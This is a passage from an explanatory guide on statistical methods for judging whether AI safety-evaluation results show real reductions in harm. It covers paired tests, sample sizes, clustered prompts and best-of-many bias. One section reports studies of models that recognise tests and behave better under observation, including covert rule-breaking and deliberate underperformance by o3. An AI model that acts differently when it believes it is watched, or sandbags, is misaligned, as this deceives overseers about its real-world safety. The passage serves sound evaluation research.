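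ReAct and the critic changed the overall score by less than two points, the margin Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, but much of this drop may have come from a change in the question. When a model split up a multiple-choice question, the answer options usually didn't reach the copies that worked on the parts. In a test of 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce after Gringras restored the options. Three other models recovered between 40% and 66% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered none.

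The overall figures also hide opposite changes. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

In a smaller exploratory experiment, Gringras asked five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On BBQ, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% with multiple choice to 99.2% with open-ended answers. Unsafe answers fell by about 85%, from 34 of 600 to 5, with no change to the models. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored highest with multiple choice (57% against 42% for Opus), but Opus scored highest with open-ended answers (75% against 60% for GPT-5.2). Software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while an LLM judge graded the open-ended ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and grading.

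The estimated format effect on BBQ fell from 16.2 points in the post to 4.8 in the later paper, because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% while the open-ended score stayed the same. The lower estimate should replace the higher one, and the revision is another reason to save the raw responses and check them by hand. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an error in the software that extracted answers had earlier produced a false 48-point difference on one benchmark.

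When test conditions change, the baseline is the old model retested under the new conditions. In the running example, if the developer had changed the judge between the two tests, the 10 harmful responses would no longer be a fair comparison. The new judge would have to score the old version's saved responses too. If the prompts or the surrounding software had changed, the old version would have to generate new responses.

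Testing both versions under several conditions that users will meet is safer still, since Gringras's results show that the same change can help one model and harm another. His benchmarks didn't cover deception or dangerous knowledge, so the size of these effects in those areas is unknown. He also used Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, to build the testing software. When he left Opus out, the map-reduce effect shrank to 5.6 points but remained.

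### Recognition of the test

If a new version recognises tests more often, its harm rate can fall even if it would behave no better in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests and in 10% of the others. If the old version recognises 20% of the tasks as tests, its overall rate is 8.2%. If the new version behaves the same way in each situation but recognises 60% of the tasks as tests, its rate is 4.6%. The developer would report 44% less misbehaviour, although the new version differs only in how often it recognises tests.

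In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to separate the two explanations in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. On 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers therefore altered that reasoning, and found that recognising a test made the model less likely to act covertly, while failing to recognise one made it more likely. They concluded that recognition could explain part of the fall, so the fall may overstate the benefit in real use.

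Test awareness may also explain some of the fall in flags in OpenAI's coding simulation, where GPT-6 Astra showed signs of it in about seven percentage points more of its trajectories than its predecessor did. If awareness prevented all misbehaviour and was equally likely in every task, this increase would lower flags by only about 7%, but they fell by 53%. But awareness may be more common in tasks that tempt a model to misbehave, in which case it could explain more of the fall. OpenAI's separate comparison of tasks without signs of awareness is useful because it doesn't depend on awareness being equally likely in every task.

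A model may recognize a test without saying so. To account for this, a developer can make tests look more like real work, or add and remove cues that suggest a test and see whether the difference between model versions persists. Measuring only whether a model recognizes tests isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that, in open models, the ability to detect a test and the tendency to behave differently in one can diverge substantially.

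Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that some apparent misalignment in tests comes from models giving researchers the behaviour they seem to be looking for, though it doesn't rule out deliberate scheming. A new version that is less eager to please might therefore misbehave less in such tests without being any safer in use.

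The following comparisons address the rival explanations:

| Rival explanation | Null baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Greater capability | The score predicted from capability alone | The gain is larger than general ability would explain |
| More refusals | A constant or random refuser, also tested on harmless requests | The model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones |
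| Incoherent answers | Constant nonsense, scored by the same grader | The score reflects more than an inability to answer |
| Further training of any kind | The same training on matched neutral data | The safety content of the data made a difference |
| A lucky training run | Repeated runs of both kinds of training with other seeds | The method works across runs |
| Changed test conditions | The old version tested under the new conditions | The change in the model affected the score |
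| Recognition of the test | The score predicted from the change in recognition alone | The improvement exceeds what measured recognition would explain |

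## How many test cases does it take to show that a harm rate has fallen?

A developer has to show that a harm rate fell by more than chance would explain before asking what lowered it. This is hard to show with 40 prompts, even when the rate appears to drop by more than half, and it can take tens of thousands of prompts when the harm is rare.

### The paired test on 40 prompts

In the running example, eight prompts went from harmful to safe, two went from safe to harmful, and 30 kept the same verdict. The exact paired test, a version of McNemar's test, ignores the 30 because they favour neither version. If the change made no difference, each of the other ten prompts was equally likely to move in either direction, so the question is how often ten fair coin tosses give eight or more heads. There are 45 ways to get exactly eight, 10 ways to get nine and one way to get ten, out of 1,024 possible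 sequences:

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.055

This is the one-sided p-value. A developer who would have taken an equally lopsided rise just as seriously has to count that outcome too, which doubles the p-value to 0.11. The fall from 10 harmful responses to 4 is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The two totals alone don't determine this p-value. The same fall from 10 to 4 could have come about in other ways:

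| Harmful both times | Improved | Worsened | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

A reader who saw only the totals would have to treat the two sets of responses as unrelated samples. Fisher's exact test, the standard choice for such samples, gives a p-value of 0.14.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why pairing usually helps. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If both versions do worse on the same prompts, the covariance is positive, and the effect of drawing hard or easy prompts partly cancels. In the running example, the two sets of verdicts have a correlation of only 0.19, so pairing reduces the variance by 18%.

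An interval is more informative than the p-value. The harm rate fell by 15 percentage points, and a score interval for paired proportions, devised by the statistician Robert Newcombe, runs from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 31. The data are therefore compatible with a very large improvement and also with none. Suppose the true effect is exactly what the developer observed, with 20% of prompts improving and 5% getting worse. A fresh test of 40 prompts would then reach significance only about 36% of the time, and it would take roughly 90 prompts to raise that to 80%. (All this assumes that the developer tested a single new version and did not pick the best of several.)

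### An upper limit for one model

Sometimes a developer only wants to show that one model's harm rate is low, which takes far fewer cases than comparing two models. Suppose a model gives no harmful responses to n independent prompts. If its true harm rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

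If none of n responses is harmful, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the rule gives 0.58% and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or one response in 174. For 40 prompts, the exact limit is 7.2%. A two-sided 95% interval for 0 of 520 would extend to 0.71%.

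The same reasoning works when the count isn't zero. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, runs from the harm rate that gives a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed to the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low. For the new version's 4 harmful responses in 40, the interval is 2.8% to 23.7%.

A test with no failures is weak evidence about harms much rarer than the limit. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would get through 520 prompts with no failures 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, compared with 299 for a harm rate of 1%.

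Kaur also measures how strongly a clean result favours one harm rate over another. On 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% than if it is 0.1%. A test with one failure can still be good evidence for the lower rate. At a rate of 1%, the developer would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly seven.

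### Comparing two models

The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Kaur's paper, a single-author preprint from July 2026, simulates tests in which the harm rate falls from 1% in the old model to 0.5% in the new one. With a one-sided threshold of 0.05, AdvBench has 22.6% power and HarmBench, which Kaur counts as 400 prompts, has 18.7%. To reach 80%, a developer would need about 3,679 prompts per model.

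The usual formula for two independent samples reproduces the last figure:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates, 1.645 corresponds to the one-sided threshold, and 0.842 to 80% power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the test needs 3,679 prompts per model. A two-sided test needs 4,670, which also agrees with the preprint. The formula gives the existing benchmarks 24% and 20% power, slightly above Kaur's simulated values. These figures are all a little optimistic because the counts of harmful responses are so small. With 520 prompts per model, the developer would expect about five harmful responses from the old model and two or three from the new one, and a one-sided Fisher's exact test would detect the difference only about 13% of the time.

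The same formula gives the number of prompts needed to detect a halving from other starting rates:

| Old harm rate | New harm rate | Prompts per model | Harmful responses expected from the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 118 | 29 |
| 8% | 4% | 433 | 35 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 3,679 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 37,065 | 37 |

The last column hardly changes. The chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate depends on the number of failures, and a developer needs around 30 to 40 from the old model to have a good chance of detecting a halving.

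Kaur's calculation treats the two models' results as independent, but a developer who gives both models the same prompts can use fewer of them. In the most favourable case, the new model fails only on prompts where the old one also failed. An exact one-sided test then needs at least five prompts to improve, and if the harm rate halves from 1%, about 1,340 prompts give an 80% chance of that. Real tests will need between 1,340 and Kaur's 3,679 prompts, because responses are random and some prompts will get worse by chance.

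Miller gives a paired version of the sample-size formula, with an example in which detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions. The correct number is about 730, because two scores with a variance of 1/12 each and a correlation of 0.5 have a difference with variance 1/12, where Miller writes 1/9. Few public safety sets are even that large. Beyer and colleagues report that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI would have been inconclusive on the public test sets alone. Guan and colleagues also had large internal test sets.

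### Prompts that resemble one another

These calculations assume independent prompts, but developers often write many prompts from one template, changing only a name or a topic. If the model refuses one of them it will probably refuse the others too. Suppose each template produces m prompts and any two scores from the same template correlate at r. The variance of the average score is then larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor called the *design effect*:

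1 + (m−1)r

The formula comes from adding up the covariances. Each score has m−1 others from its own template, and each of those adds r. The design effect therefore rises from 1 when r is zero, where every prompt counts as an independent case, to m when r is 1, where each template counts as a single case. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and AdvBench's 520 prompts would have an effective sample size of about 153.

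*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on different versions of the same problem correlated at about 0.74. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from just ten templates. By the formula, 100 problems from ten templates were equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

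Software tasks from the same repository were much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was typically about 0.03, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Neither benchmark measures harm, so we can't assume these correlations hold for safety prompts. But r can vary widely, so a developer has to estimate it.

The usual remedy is *clustered* standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group. In Miller's comparison of real test results, clustering tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark but raised it by only 10% on another. But the method needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu used a related technique, resampling whole templates instead of single problems, and the intervals for ten templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. For 40 software tasks from one repository, the intervals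 never contained the true score, because one repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Widening the ordinary intervals using a correlation estimated from earlier results restored coverage to between 93% and 98%.

In the running example, the developer should check where the ten changed prompts came from. If the eight that improved were all wordings of the same request, the exact test's coin tosses would not be independent, and the evidence would be closer to one improvement than to eight. For a paired comparison, the relevant r is the correlation between changes in verdict within a template. It may be smaller than the correlation between the verdicts themselves, because difficulty that a template poses for both versions tends to cancel out when their verdicts are compared.

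### Several responses to the same prompt

Asking for several responses per prompt raises the same problem, with the prompt in place of the template. The Claude 2 model card, which counted harmful prompts rather than harmful responses, is an early example. Kaur calculates an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for its rate of 4 in 328 prompts. If one harmful response out of five was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a per-response rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts.

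*The Instability of Safety* (December 2025) measured how much responses to the same prompt vary, and found that a single response agreed with the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. It tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four *temperatures* (the temperature sets how much randomness there is in the choice of each word). An LLM judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

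Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 answers. Part of this came from the middle label, partial compliance. Merging it with one of the other two labels lowered the average share from 25% to 18% or 11%, depending on which. Requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable. The judge also added some variation. For one model, it gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 prompts whose five answers at temperature zero were identical, character for character.

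These percentages don't translate directly into errors in a harm rate. The share of prompts that ever change label grows with the number of responses, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the total. The majority verdict is also an odd standard for safety, because it counts a prompt as safe even if it draws a harmful response 40% of the time. In the running example, two runs of an unchanged model could disagree on as many as five or six of the 40 prompts. The paired test allows for these random changes, since they are equally likely to go either way, but they still make a real improvement harder to detect.

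The study recommends at least three responses per prompt, or ten when pooling across temperatures. Miller's formula shows what that achieves. Let Var(x) be the variance between prompts in their true harm rates, and σ² the average variance of responses to the same prompt. With K responses to each of n prompts, the variance of the overall rate is

(Var(x) + σ²/K) / n

Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term. If the prompts' harm rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Ten responses to each of 40 prompts then carry as much information as single responses to 100 prompts. The design effect gives the same answer. Responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 1/3, so the design effect is 1 + 9/3 = 4, and the 400 responses are equivalent to 400/4 = 100 independent ones. Even unlimited responses to the 40 prompts would carry no more information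 than single responses to 120 prompts.

Setting the temperature to zero makes responses more consistent, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce the variance. In the same example, each prompt would then produce a harmful response either every time or never. The variance between prompts would triple to 1/4, the total variance of single responses before the change, and sampling more responses per prompt could no longer reduce it. The result would also apply to a temperature setting that users may not have.

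### Normal approximations and exact methods

Statisticians who want error bars on safety tests disagree about how to calculate them. Miller recommends the *normal approximation*, which relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent cases approximately follow a bell curve. For a harm rate p measured on n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

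Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that researchers shouldn't use the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and known true scores, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed cases many times, had similar problems. They prefer the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the normal one, or a Bayesian interval based on the starting assumption that every true rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval safe but wider than necessary.

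For 40 prompts the methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | 0 harmful responses | 4 harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 0.7% to 19.3% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.8% | 4.0% to 23.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 8.8% | 2.8% to 23.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 8.6% | 4.1% to 23.1% |

The normal approximation turns a clean result on 40 prompts into certainty that the model is harmless. The other three nearly agree.

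Safety tests are a harder case than the tests Bowyer and colleagues simulated, because harm rates are often close to zero, while the true scores in the simulations were spread over the whole range. If the true harm rate is 1%, a test of 100 prompts will record no failures 37% of the time, and the normal interval will then miss the true rate. Its coverage is therefore about 63%. With 500 prompts, coverage is still about 87%, so "a few hundred" cases are not enough to make the normal approximation reliable for rare harms. The number of failures is a better guide to whether the approximation is reliable than the number of prompts.

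The choice of method can also decide whether an improvement counts as significant. In the running example, Miller's paired formula gives a p-value of 0.0495 and an interval from 0.03 to 29.97 points, which just excludes zero, while the exact test gives a p-value of 0.11. The exact test is conservative because, with ten changed prompts, the next smaller p-value it can produce is 0.02, so a nominal 5% threshold is in effect a 2% threshold. A common compromise, the mid-p value, counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.065. A developer who chose among these methods after seeing the data could report whichever result they preferred.

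Bowyer and colleagues note that Bayesian methods can give the probability that one model is better. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely in advance for the share of changes that are improvements, then eight improvements in ten changes give a 96.7% probability that improvements outnumber deteriorations in the long run. This sounds much more convincing than a p-value of 0.11, but it depends on the starting assumption, which gives no weight to the possibility that the change did nothing. Someone who initially gave that possibility a 50% probability would still give it 33% after seeing the data. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations also favour their Bayesian intervals somewhat, because they drew the true scores from the same distribution used to construct the intervals. They report, however, that the intervals generally held up at least as well as normal ones when they drew the scores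 from a different distribution.

Both papers recommend pairing and allowing for clusters, and Miller's theory is explicitly for large numbers of questions, so the two sides disagree less than the dispute suggests. All the methods give practically the same answer when a test has hundreds of failures, but when it has ten, the Wilson or Bayesian interval and an exact or mid-p test are safer and take no extra work to run.

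### A handful of training runs

More prompts can make a comparison of two finished models as precise as a developer likes, but not a claim about a training method, because each training run then counts as one case. A permutation test on the runs can't give a one-sided p-value below one divided by the number of ways to assign the labels "old method" and "new method" to them. With three runs of each method, that limit is the 1 in 20 mentioned earlier, or 0.05, and the two-sided limit is 0.10.

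Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, ran into this limit while training simulated racing cars to avoid collisions. In one comparison, they tested two ways of using an image model to guide the training, with three runs of each. On the hardest track, one method averaged a reward of 21.6 and the other 63.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. That gap is very unlikely to be luck, yet the permutation test gave a p-value of exactly 0.05. It would have given the same value if the highest run of one method had been just below the lowest run of the other, because the test uses only the order of the results when they separate completely.

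A t-test accounts for the size of the gap and would give a far smaller p-value, but it assumes roughly normal variation between runs, which three runs are too few to confirm. Without that assumption, adding runs quickly lowers the smallest possible two-sided p-value, to 0.029 with four runs of each method and 0.008 with five. The extra runs matter most when a developer tests several harms at once. A Bonferroni correction for five harms lowers the threshold to 0.01, so a two-sided test of this kind needs at least five runs per method, however large the gap.

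### When a test finds no significant change

If a new version really did reduce harmful responses as much as the running example suggests, a 40-prompt test would still fail to show a significant improvement nearly two times in three. A developer who discarded every change that failed such a test would lose many good ones. This is a reason to collect more cases, or to keep a promising change while describing its benefit as unproven, but it doesn't justify announcing the benefit.

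The mistake is more dangerous when the change is for the worse. If the running example were reversed, so that two prompts improved and eight got worse, the harm rate would rise from 10% to 25% and the p-value would again be 0.11. The developer could truthfully write that the test found "no statistically significant increase in harm", although the interval would include increases of up to 31 points. Low power also makes increases in harm hard to detect. In Kaur's set-up, AdvBench would detect a doubling of the harm rate from 0.5% to 1% only 22.6% of the time.

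A developer who wants to claim that a change did no harm needs a different test, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test. The developer decides beforehand how large a rise in the harm rate would be tolerable, and claims success only if the confidence interval excludes any larger rise. Suppose a change has no real effect, but random variation changes the verdict on 10% of prompts. With a one-sided threshold of 0.05, the developer would need about 250 prompts for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of five percentage points, and about 1,550 for a rise of two points.

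The threshold can also depend on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily, and Kaur derives it from the ratio of those two harms. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100 before release is justified. Favouring a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% that strongly takes 915 prompts without a failure, and favouring 0.05% over 0.1% takes 9,204.

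For the most serious harms, a developer may have good reason to act on a single failure. If a model gives working instructions for a dangerous weapon, and does so again when asked again, the developer knows it can produce them without having to compare rates. As Kaur notes, finding no failures on other prompts is hardly evidence against this.

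## How much can a score rise from reusing the same test cases?

The exact test gave the running example a one-sided p-value of 0.055, assuming that the developer tested only one new version. But developers often try several versions and keep the one with the best score. That version's score probably reflects luck as well as merit, so it tends to overstate how good the version is. This error is *best-of-many bias*, which many researchers call the winner's curse.

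### The best of ten ineffective changes

Suppose the developer tries ten variants of the change on the same 40 prompts, and none of them affects safety. Each variant changes the verdict on ten prompts, and each changed verdict is equally likely to be an improvement or a regression. Any given variant then shows eight or more improvements with probability 0.055. If the variants' results are independent, the probability that none of the ten reaches eight improvements is (1 − 0.055)¹⁰, or 0.57. So the best of the ten matches or beats the result in the running example with probability 0.43.

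| Ineffective variants tried | Chance that the best has at least 8 improvements | Average apparent fall in harm rate for the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points |
| 5 | 25% | 9 points |
| 10 | 43% | 12 points |
| 20 | 68% | 14 points |

With 20 variants, the average apparent fall is almost as large as the 15-point fall in the running example.

The results won't be fully independent, because the developer compares every variant with the same 40 responses from the old version. If those responses happened to be unusually harmful, all the variants would look better. Sharing these responses makes it somewhat less likely that at least one variant reaches eight improvements, but more likely that several do.

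A developer who tried ten variants should therefore report a p-value of about 0.43 for the best one. Even nine improvements out of ten would give 0.10, and only ten out of ten would pass the usual threshold. The count has to include discarded variants, and it can become very large when the search is automated. In one project, automated researchers tried about 150 methods per failure. With 150 ineffective variants, the best would almost certainly show at least eight improvements.

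### A good choice with an inflated score

Choosing the variant with the best score is still sensible, because it will usually be better than average if the variants really differ. Suppose their true effects follow a normal distribution with variance V, and the test adds normal noise with variance W. On average, the share of the winner's lead over the other variants that is real is

V / (V + W)

If the verdicts on ten of 40 prompts change at random, the noise has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, only about a fifth of the winner's lead is real. With 400 prompts and the same proportion of changed verdicts, the share rises to about 72%.

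*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this shrinkage in a system that revises its own instructions. In each round, a language model received the current instruction and four failures, then wrote four new versions. The researchers compared the versions' scores on small selection sets of 8 to 256 items with their accuracy on held-out items. Across nine settings, the share of the measured gain that remained on the held-out items was about what the noise alone would predict.

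Using scores on reused test cases to choose a version of a model often does not lead to a worse choice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for cases in which further tuning raised the score on the tuning data but led to a setting that did worse on new data, and found no such effect in about 60% of tuning runs. A developer may therefore have picked a good version and still report an inflated score for it. Statistical corrections can reduce the inflation, though *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that nearly tied models remain hard to rank afterwards.

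### The maximum random baseline

The same problem affects the tools that developers use to measure safety. Suppose the developer wants an LLM judge to tell harmful responses from harmless ones, and tries 20 wordings of its instructions on the same 40 labelled responses. The best wording gets 65% right. Comparing this score with the 50% that guessing would get on average is misleading, because the developer picked the best of 20 attempts.

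Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing it with the best of 20 guessers. Let F(k) be the probability that one random classifier gets at most k of n cases right, which comes from the binomial distribution. The probability that all t classifiers get at most k right is F(k)ᵗ, so the probability that the best gets exactly k right is F(k)ᵗ − F(k−1)ᵗ. The *maximum random baseline* is the expected accuracy of the best:

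(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)ᵗ − F(k−1)ᵗ], summed over k from 0 to n

On 40 cases with two classes, the best of 20 judges guessing at random would score about 65% on average. The developer's best wording, chosen from 20 tries, did no better. The chance of getting at least 26 of 40 (65%) right is 4% for a single random judge and 56% for the best of 20.

The baseline depends strongly on the number of cases. It is 57.5% with 100 cases and ten tries, but reaching 57.5% with 1,000 cases would take more than 10,000 tries.

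Yauney and Mimno applied the maximum random baseline to six language models with about 7 billion parameters each, which they had compressed to make the tasks harder. The 16 multiple-choice tasks had between 32 and 200 cases each. For each model, task and number of worked examples in the prompt (one, two or four), the researchers tried up to 200 selections of examples and recorded the best accuracy. Of the 288 results, 255 were above the ordinary guessing baseline but only 199 were above the maximum random baseline, so the stricter comparison removed 22% of the apparently above-chance results. Five of the 16 tasks accounted for 51 of the 56 results removed.

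The researchers also checked whether the baseline predicts success on new cases. They repeatedly split each task's cases, chose the best prompt on three quarters of them and tested it on the rest. The chosen prompt beat guessing on the held-out cases 73% of the time. The ordinary baseline was right about this outcome slightly more often than the maximum baseline (82% against 79%), but gave many more false positives. So the maximum baseline is more useful to a developer who particularly wants to avoid claiming success too early.

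Narrowly beating the maximum random baseline isn't strong evidence either, because the baseline is an average that the best of t random classifiers will exceed fairly often. Yauney and Mimno also give the probability that the best random classifier does at least as well as the observed result, which works like a p-value. This calculation assumes the classifiers are independent. Prompts that produce similar answers, like correlated features, amount to fewer independent tries, so the baseline may be too strict.

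It also requires knowing t, which authors seldom report. In a random sample of 20 conference papers on prompting with examples, Yauney and Mimno found three that said they reported the best of several prompts. Only one of the three reported how many times it had used the validation set.

### Learning the answers from the scores

The calculations so far assume that the developer only picks a winner. A developer can gain much more by using earlier scores to build the next version. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this for machine-learning competitions, in which contestants submit answers to a set of test cases and a public leaderboard shows their scores. A contestant who knows nothing about the task can climb the leaderboard as follows:

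1. Write k random lists of yes-or-no answers to the n cases.
2. Submit each list and record its score.
3. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
4. For each case, submit the answer that the majority of the remaining lists give.

A random list gets n/2 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The lists that the contestant keeps are slightly lucky. They get about 0.4√n more than half the answers right, so each one answers any particular case correctly with probability

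1/2 + 0.4/√n

About k/2 lists remain. On each case, the expected number of correct votes minus incorrect ones is (k/2) × 0.8/√n, or 0.4k/√n. The standard deviation of this margin is only √(k/2), about 0.7√k. The expected margin is therefore about 0.56√(k/n) standard deviations. When k is much smaller than n, this raises the probability of a correct majority by about 0.4 times that amount, so the final accuracy is roughly

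1/2 + 0.23 × √(k/n)

The square root of k appears because adding lists increases the expected margin in proportion to k but the noise only in proportion to √k. For the same reason, the developer in the deception-probe example got a strong signature by averaging the ten noise features.

With 4,000 cases and 400 random lists, the majority vote would score about 57%, compared with about 52% for the best single list. With 40 cases and 100 lists, it would score about 80%, compared with 70%. On new cases, its accuracy would be 50% whatever the number of lists. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard score kept improving, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near chance. (They also designed a leaderboard that resists the attack, one of several protected ways of reusing a test.)

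Ordinary tuning by safety developers can have an effect similar to submitting random answers. Suppose a developer adds sentences to a model's standing instructions one at a time, tests each on the same 40 prompts, and combines all those that lower the harm rate. Some sentences will be kept because they happen to suit those prompts, and their lucky effects can add up. The resulting gain can exceed the best-of-many bias for the same number of tries, though it need not follow the formula above, because sentences interact in ways that votes do not.

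### Little overfitting on large public test sets

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that reusing a test set invalidates its statistical guarantees in theory. Still, researchers have reused some test sets for years with surprisingly little damage.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, collecting 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

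Recht and colleagues conclude that scores dropped because the new images were slightly harder, and the pattern across models suggests that overfitting was not the cause. If tuning on the old test sets had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had built on years of earlier results. But the best models tended to lose less. On CIFAR-10, the top model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method that predated modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. The models' ranking hardly changed. When the researchers selected the easiest candidate images, ImageNet scores returned almost to their original level.

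In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could check their progress repeatedly on a public leaderboard, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One exception was a competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson, where the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also shows competitions with large gaps between public and final scores, although differences between the two sets of cases could partly explain them.

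Researchers have proposed several reasons why reuse usually did so little harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) emphasises that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand models count as far fewer independent tries. Blum and Hardt point out that many people use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best. Because these people ignore small fluctuations, they learn much less about the test labels than the contestant with random lists does. Having many classes also makes overfitting harder, and ImageNet has 1,000.

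### From 50,000 images to 40 prompts

The original ImageNet scores came from 50,000 images, and CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. With that many cases, choosing the highest-scoring model inflates its score little by chance. Suppose 100 independent models all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 50,000 cases, the best score would on average be only about 0.4 percentage points too high. It would be about 7 points too high on 200 cases and 14 on 40 cases, where an 80% rate of safe responses would look like 94%.

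How much the models differ also matters. The ImageNet models in the study by Recht and colleagues ranged from roughly 20% to more than 80% accuracy, so V in the formula above was far larger than W. A safety developer is more likely to be choosing among similar versions of one model with a small test, so V and the number of cases are both small, and luck has more influence on which version wins.

Safety verdicts are also usually binary, so they lack the protection against overfitting that many classes provide. Developers normally read the harmful responses as well as the score, which helps them find faults but also lets them fix the particular prompts that failed without fixing the general problem.

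Variants of one model often make the same mistakes, and this similarity somewhat limits overfitting in small tests as well. It doesn't remove the noise from sampling responses, which varies between runs. Evidence from large test sets is therefore a weak guide to how much scores will be inflated on a test of 40 prompts.

Even the reassuring results were mostly about rankings. A drop of 11 points on ImageNet left the order of the models nearly intact, but a developer who claims a harm rate of 10% is claiming something about the rate itself, which could be very different on new prompts even if the developer had never tuned on the old ones.

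### A safety test that influenced development

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) disclose this kind of reuse unusually clearly in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer with a method called ESPG. The method randomly changes the model's weights, moves the model towards the changes that raise its safety score, and pulls the weights back towards their starting values. They trained the model on 30 prompts and tested it on 200 others, all harmful, with eight responses to each. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, a drop of 5.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 7.6).

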